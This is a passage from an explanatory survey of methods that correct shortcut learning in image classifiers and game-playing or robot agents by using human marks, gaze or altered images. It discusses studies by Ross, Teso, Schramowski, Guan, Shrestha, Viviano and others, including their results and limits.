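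The inner sum runs over all classes, and λ sets how strongly the marks affect training. The method shrinks gradients in irrelevant regions instead of enlarging them in relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

Suppose a network has two inputs, a dog's face F and a lawn L, each 1 when present and 0 when absent. It classifies each image as "Pomeranian" or "other", with the logit for "other" fixed at 0. Every Pomeranian in the training set stands on a lawn, and a person has marked the lawn as irrelevant. The gradient inside the penalty is then the lawn's weight times (1 − 2p), where p is the probability of "Pomeranian".

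| Network | Logit | p | Ordinary error | Penalty | Total with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both: F + L | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | (1 × −0.76)² = 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Uses the face: 2F | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |

The mark can separate these networks, but the labels can't, because the two networks assign the same probability to any given training photograph. Training with the penalty moves weight from the lawn to the face.

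λ is hard to choose because researchers normally pick the setting that gives the best accuracy on held-out images, and here those images contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two terms are of similar size, which meant a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments. If λ is far too high, the network doesn't learn from the labels, and its accuracy is no better than chance.

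The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square depended on the digit, and in the test images it was random. Without marks, the network was 99.6% accurate on the training images and 55% accurate on the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, which is what the same network achieves on ordinary digits.

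In another experiment, tiny coloured images followed two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Without marks, the network always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant made it learn the top-row rule instead. This required marking about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

Ross and colleagues also describe a version that needs no marks. The software trains a network, treats the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trains another network, and repeats. A person then chooses among networks that rely on different evidence. For the digits, the second network stopped relying on the squares, but by the last round the network partly relied on them again.

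### Correcting the map and altering the image

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, turn correction into a conversation between a person and a model. Their method, CAIPI, repeats these steps:

1. The software picks an unlabelled image, usually one that the model finds hard to classify.
2. It shows the person the model's label and a LIME map.
3. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label is right but the map highlights something irrelevant, the person marks that region.
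4. The software makes copies of the image in which the marked region has different contents, and gives them the same label.
5. It adds the image and the copies to the training data and trains the model again.

For the Pomeranian, the copies might show the dog in front of random pixels. A network that relied on the lawn would get these images wrong, so the ordinary loss is enough to discourage the shortcut. The method works with any classifier, even one without gradients.

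However, the new contents matter. Teso and Kersting suggest, as one option, taking the same region from other images of the same class. If the Pomeranians always stand on grass, this would replace one lawn with another, and the network would learn nothing from the change.

They tested the copies on small pictures of clothing with the same kind of misleading square. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy of each training image and 85% with three. Ross and colleagues' penalty also gave 85%. But the experiment didn't test the interaction with a person, because a program marked the square in every training image without a mistake.

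In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) studied real shortcuts, including the copyright tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues had found on horse photographs. After they trained the network with a penalty on the tag, its maps no longer highlighted the tag, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. One would expect accuracy to fall if the test photographs also have tags and the network has stopped using them. But the evidence that it stopped comes from the maps, which the penalty directly altered. Removing and adding the tag, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, would be a stronger test.

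Their main case is better supported. They trained networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus, using leaf discs laid on a nutrient gel. The maps showed that the networks often relied on the gel, whose colour differed slightly between the two groups. A biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so the researchers penalised the networks for relying on anything outside the leaf.

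For the network that saw a wide range of wavelengths, accuracy fell from 99% to 95%. The researchers then replaced the background in the test images so that the network could no longer rely on it. With one replacement, the original network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. With another, the scores were 50% and 82%. These results show that the correction changed the network's behaviour as well as its saliency maps.

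The correction failed for a network given ordinary colour images. The network still used the background to some extent under every setting the researchers tried. They attribute this to the leaves, which differ less between healthy and infected plants at the wavelengths those images record. Even when marks steer a network away from a cue, they can't supply the evidence it would need instead.

Seeing the maps during training also affected how much people trusted the model. Schramowski and colleagues randomly assigned 106 people to watch a simulated model improve with no explanations, with explanations that settled on the right rule, or with ones that settled on a wrong rule. All three groups saw the same predictions. The wrong explanations lowered people's trust even when the model's answers had become completely accurate.

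### Marking what matters to an agent

A game-playing agent has no correct label for each frame, so a trainer has to judge its actions. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020), the trainer watches a recording of the agent's play, labels actions "good" or "bad", and marks the objects that matter for the decision. In the driving game Enduro, for example, software outlines the cars and lanes, and the trainer deselects the irrelevant ones. The method, EXPAND, uses this feedback alongside the game's rewards.

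The trainer's judgements change the agent's Q-values by adding losses to the usual ones in training. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 2, 1.5 and 1. If the trainer calls the second action good, the loss is the gap between its Q-value and the highest one, 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If the trainer calls the first action bad, the loss is the gap between its Q-value and the second-highest one, plus a margin. With a margin of 0.1, the loss is 2 − 1.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

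The software makes copies of the frame with everything outside the marked boxes blurred at several strengths, and applies the same "good" or "bad" to each copy. It also penalises any difference between the agent's Q-values for the original frame and for the copies. This teaches the agent not to use what is outside the boxes. In Enduro, for example, an agent whose choices depend on the scenery would incur a loss whenever the scenery is blurred. Greydanus and colleagues had used similar blurring to find out which parts of a frame an agent uses.

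Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on a simple taxi game and four Atari games. Trained agents supplied the judgements, and hand-written rules supplied the marks. EXPAND learned to play the taxi game and Pong nearly perfectly with 35% less feedback. In Enduro, it reached a score of 60 after 80,000 samples, compared with 120,000 for DQN-TAMER, an earlier method that uses judgements alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent did no better when trained with marks than without them.

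Human trainers took part only in Enduro, where they had at most 30 minutes. They gave an average of 2,405 judgements without marks and 16% fewer, 2,026, with marks. The agents trained with marks still did significantly better, so in this game the marks more than made up for the lost judgements. However, each method had only three runs, and the marking was quick because software had already outlined the objects.

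In the same study, Guan and colleagues tried a more direct approach, penalising the agent when its saliency map differed from the trainer's marks. The agent failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games. They suggest that matching the marks conflicted with earning reward, and that reinforcement learning is too unstable to cope with both aims.

### Learning from players' eyes

People also show what matters by where they look, without having to mark anything. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *AGIL*, recorded the eye movements and key presses of three amateur players as they played eight Atari games. The game moved forward only when the player acted, so players had time to look around.

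They first trained a network to predict where a player would look. They then trained a second network to predict the player's action from the frame and a copy of it in which each pixel is multiplied by the predicted gaze at that point. The copy is bright where a player would look and dark elsewhere. Learning to copy a person's actions is called imitation learning.

Fifteen minutes of recordings were enough to predict gaze well in most games, although predictions were less accurate for a player whose data the network had not been trained on. Itti and Koch's older kind of saliency map, which marks what stands out on the screen, did worse than chance at predicting gaze in five of the eight games, so what stands out is evidently a poor guide to what a player needs to see.

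According to *Atari-HEAD* (2019), a dataset of such recordings, gaze data raised the scores of imitating agents by an average of 115%. Scores rose by 20% in Berzerk, 112% in Alien and 1,138% in Breakout. The Breakout score rose only from 1.3 points to 16.1, which is still poor play, but such large percentages pull the average up.

Later methods were designed to make gaze easier to use. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) presents one that adds no learnable parameters to the agent and can work with any imitation method. *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* (2021) describes a network trained to predict both a person's actions and their gaze in a robotics task that could not be paused. It completed the task significantly more often than plain imitation did, and by shorter routes.

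The saliency maps of agents that learn from rewards alone also come to resemble human gaze somewhat. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used the 2018 blur method to make maps for agents in six Atari games, and compared the maps with predicted human gaze on the same frames. The average correlation was 0.17 before training and 0.32 after it. During training, this similarity to human gaze rose and fell with the agents' scores (a correlation of 0.81).

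Two quantities that both rise during training will tend to correlate whether or not one causes the other. Guo and colleagues have some evidence that this doesn't fully explain the link. Similarity to a map of movement on the screen had a much weaker correlation with the scores, at 0.40, and among finished agents trained with other algorithms, the more human-like ones also tended to score higher. But an agent that plays well may look at the ball because it has learned to use it. If so, forcing a weak agent's map to resemble a person's would not give it that skill.

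The comparison may be more useful for deciding what kind of help an agent needs. For each of five games, Guo and colleagues examined 100 frames in which the agent was about to lose a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's maps were less human-like than usual, often because they missed an enemy that a person would watch. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps were more human-like than usual. They highlighted the ghost, but the agent still ran into it. Marking the ghost would probably not help such an agent much, but telling it that the move was bad might.

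Gaze is also an incomplete record of what a person uses, because people remember things they have already looked at. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend penalising an agent for ignoring what a person looks at, but not for also using other parts of the screen.

### Would the wrong marks have worked as well?

Training with marks can improve accuracy even if the marks do not teach the model where to look. Any extra term in the loss makes it harder for a network to fit its training data closely. This effect, called regularisation, can by itself improve results on new data.

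Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this on systems that answer questions about photographs. Such a system may learn that the answer to "What colour is the banana?" is usually "yellow" and ignore the photograph. The researchers used a dataset whose common answers differ between training and test, so a system with this habit scores poorly. Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this dataset by making a network's gradients larger in the regions people considered important. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the wrong regions.

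| Regions treated as important | Test accuracy, HINT | Test accuracy, SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Those indicated by people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Those people considered irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, and redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between right and wrong regions were not statistically significant. Networks trained on different regions also tended to get the same questions right, agreeing on about 90% of them. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work by making the network forget the common answers. To check this, they used no regions and trained the network, on 1% of the data, to give every answer a score of zero, which resulted in a test accuracy of 48.9%.

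The human marks had some effect on the gradients. With HINT, 30% of correct answers depended most on one of the three regions people considered most relevant, and with SCR, 20% did. Both figures were higher than with the wrong regions. This improvement did not raise accuracy, and most correct answers were still not properly based on the photograph.

This is strong evidence about HINT and SCR, but it doesn't apply to every method. In Ross and colleagues' coloured images, marking the corners made the network switch to the rule about the top row. General regularisation would not be expected to favour one rule over the other, so the location of the marks must have mattered. Guan and colleagues compared EXPAND with blurring and cropping that didn't use the trainer's marks, and neither helped the agent. They did not try deliberately marking the wrong objects, which would have been the closest equivalent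 to Shrestha and colleagues' test.

### Better maps without better diagnoses

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found that making a model use the right region often doesn't improve both its saliency map and its accuracy at a new hospital. They had set out to confirm that it would, as one would expect if the model fails there because it relies on the wrong region.

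The researchers built two chest X-ray tasks, each with a shortcut. In one, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one collection of X-rays, while most of those in the test set came from another. In the other, pneumonia was correlated with the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and this correlation was reversed in the test set. Experts had drawn boxes around the pneumonia. For the heart task, the researchers only marked the edges of the image as irrelevant.

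They compared several ways of using these marks. GradMask resembles Ross and colleagues' penalty but uses the gradient of the difference between the two classes' logits. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the relevant region and penalises any change this causes in the network's internal activations. The simplest method trains only on shuffled images. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one (0.5 for guessing). It also gives the overlap between the gradient map and the relevant region, where 1 would be perfect.

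| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

On the pneumonia task, GradMask produced the best maps, but its network did no better than guessing. The most accurate network came from ActDiff, with maps slightly worse than those from ordinary training. On the heart task, networks trained on shuffled images were the most accurate, and their maps had not improved either. Maps and accuracy did improve together in an artificial task with crosses and a misleading box. The digits with grey squares are a similar task, so success on them is weak evidence that a method will work on X-rays.

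Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of the failure may not be confined to one part of the image. The direction of an X-ray affects how the lungs look as well as the shoulders, so a network could exploit it while using only the marked region. They also point out that their datasets were small and the reversals severe. When the training and test patients came from the same mixture, ActDiff reduced AUC for the heart from 0.93 to 0.63. A hospital that doesn't know whether its data contain a shortcut would risk making its model worse by using ActDiff.

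Ross and colleagues' penalty did badly in both tasks, perhaps partly because of its formula. With two classes, the penalty contains the factor (1 − 2p), which is zero when the network is undecided. A network can therefore lower the penalty either by ignoring the marked region or by becoming less confident. GradMask's formula doesn't reward lower confidence in this way.

### A clean map from a network that still uses the cue

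Ross and colleagues' loss controls only the gradient, which can be zero even where a region matters a great deal. They acknowledge that gradients can be zero far from the point where the network would change its answer. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) therefore overstates the loss's effect when it describes the loss as preventing the model from focusing on the marked region.

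A third Pomeranian network uses only the lawn. Its logit is 2 × min(1, 2L), where L is the amount of lawn, from 0 to 1. With a full lawn the logit is 2, as before, so the ordinary error is 0.13. Half a lawn is enough to reach that logit, so a slight change to a full lawn has no effect. The gradient and the penalty are therefore both 0, and the total loss is the same as for the network that uses only the face. Yet removing the lawn entirely lowers the probability of "Pomeranian" from 0.88 to 0.5.

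This is the saturation problem again, but training makes it more serious. An ordinary network has no particular tendency to use cues that are missing from its map. A network trained to have small gradients on the lawn can either ignore the lawn or have a flat response to it while still using it. The loss rewards both equally, and a gradient map can't distinguish them.

Altered copies of the images close this gap. When a copy lacks the lawn but keeps the label "Pomeranian", the third network's error is 0.69, while the error of the network that uses the face stays at 0.13. This may be why methods that alter the image, such as EXPAND and ActDiff, have done better in some hard cases than methods that reshape the map. However, a network may learn to recognise the alteration. With either kind of method, people have to edit the cue in new images to find out whether the correction worked.

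### Marks or more labels?

Marking takes time that people could spend on labelling. Suppose a label takes 5 seconds and a careful outline another 10. In an hour, a person can label 720 images, or label and outline 240. Outlining is the better use of that hour only if the 240 outlined images improve the network more than the 720 with labels alone.

The advantage was much greater in Ross and colleagues' coloured images. When everything except the corners was marked as irrelevant, the network needed fewer than 100 examples to reach 95% accuracy, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. But the relevant pixels were in the same place in every image, so one mark worked for all of them. Similarly, a single rule, "ignore the background", covered the whole dataset in the sugar beet study. Marking takes far more work when each photograph needs its own outline. Marks can also slow learning. When Ross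 and colleagues marked the corners as irrelevant, the network had to use the harder rule and needed more examples than it did without marks.

Labelling time is the wrong way to compare marks with extra photographs when the data contain a perfect shortcut. If every Pomeranian stands on a lawn, another 720 photographs of the same kind won't teach the model to ignore the lawn. A few dozen photographs of Pomeranians indoors might, without any marks. So marks are most valuable when such counterexamples are hard to get, as with rare diseases or X-rays from a hospital that can't share its data.

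Schramowski and colleagues say that collecting corrections can take a lot of time and that nobody knows how many a model needs. They also warn that experts don't always know the right reasons. If an expert marked a real but unfamiliar sign of disease as irrelevant, the correction would make the model worse.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Medical imaging still suits these methods, since experts often outline disease for other purposes anyway. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) penalises the part of a Grad-CAM map that falls outside the regions experts marked. It keeps only the top half of the map's values, so that faint background activity doesn't count, and it merges all the marks on an image into one region.

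Merging the marks causes problems when an image shows several diseases. If a patient has both an enlarged heart and a lung lesion, the map for "lesion" could highlight the heart without penalty. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) avoids this by comparing each disease's map only with the marks for that disease.

Earlier training methods compared people's marks with the map for the correct class. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) instead uses the difference between the two classes' maps, much as Elisha and colleagues did for the question "Why husky and not shih-tzu?"

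Other researchers want to avoid using human marks. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) argues that outlining regions by hand is expensive and limits the size of the training set. The alternatives it reviews include methods that use a model's own saliency to decide which pixels to hide during training, and methods that train small models on explanations written by large language models.

In robotics, *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) uses a vision-language model to mark the relevant parts of a scene while a robot learns by imitation. Earlier systems relied on people to mark these parts, or recorded where people looked. The paper reports that automatic marks bring many of the same benefits: the robot needs fewer demonstrations, handles new situations better, and is less likely to rely on cues that merely coincide with the right action.

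Using a vision-language model to mark the images removes most of the human work. But a person who marks a lawn is responding to a fault in a particular network, whereas the model marks what seems relevant to the task. If the model overlooks something, the robot may learn to overlook it too. Someone would still need to check a sample of the marks, and to move or remove the marked objects to see whether the robot's behaviour depends on them.
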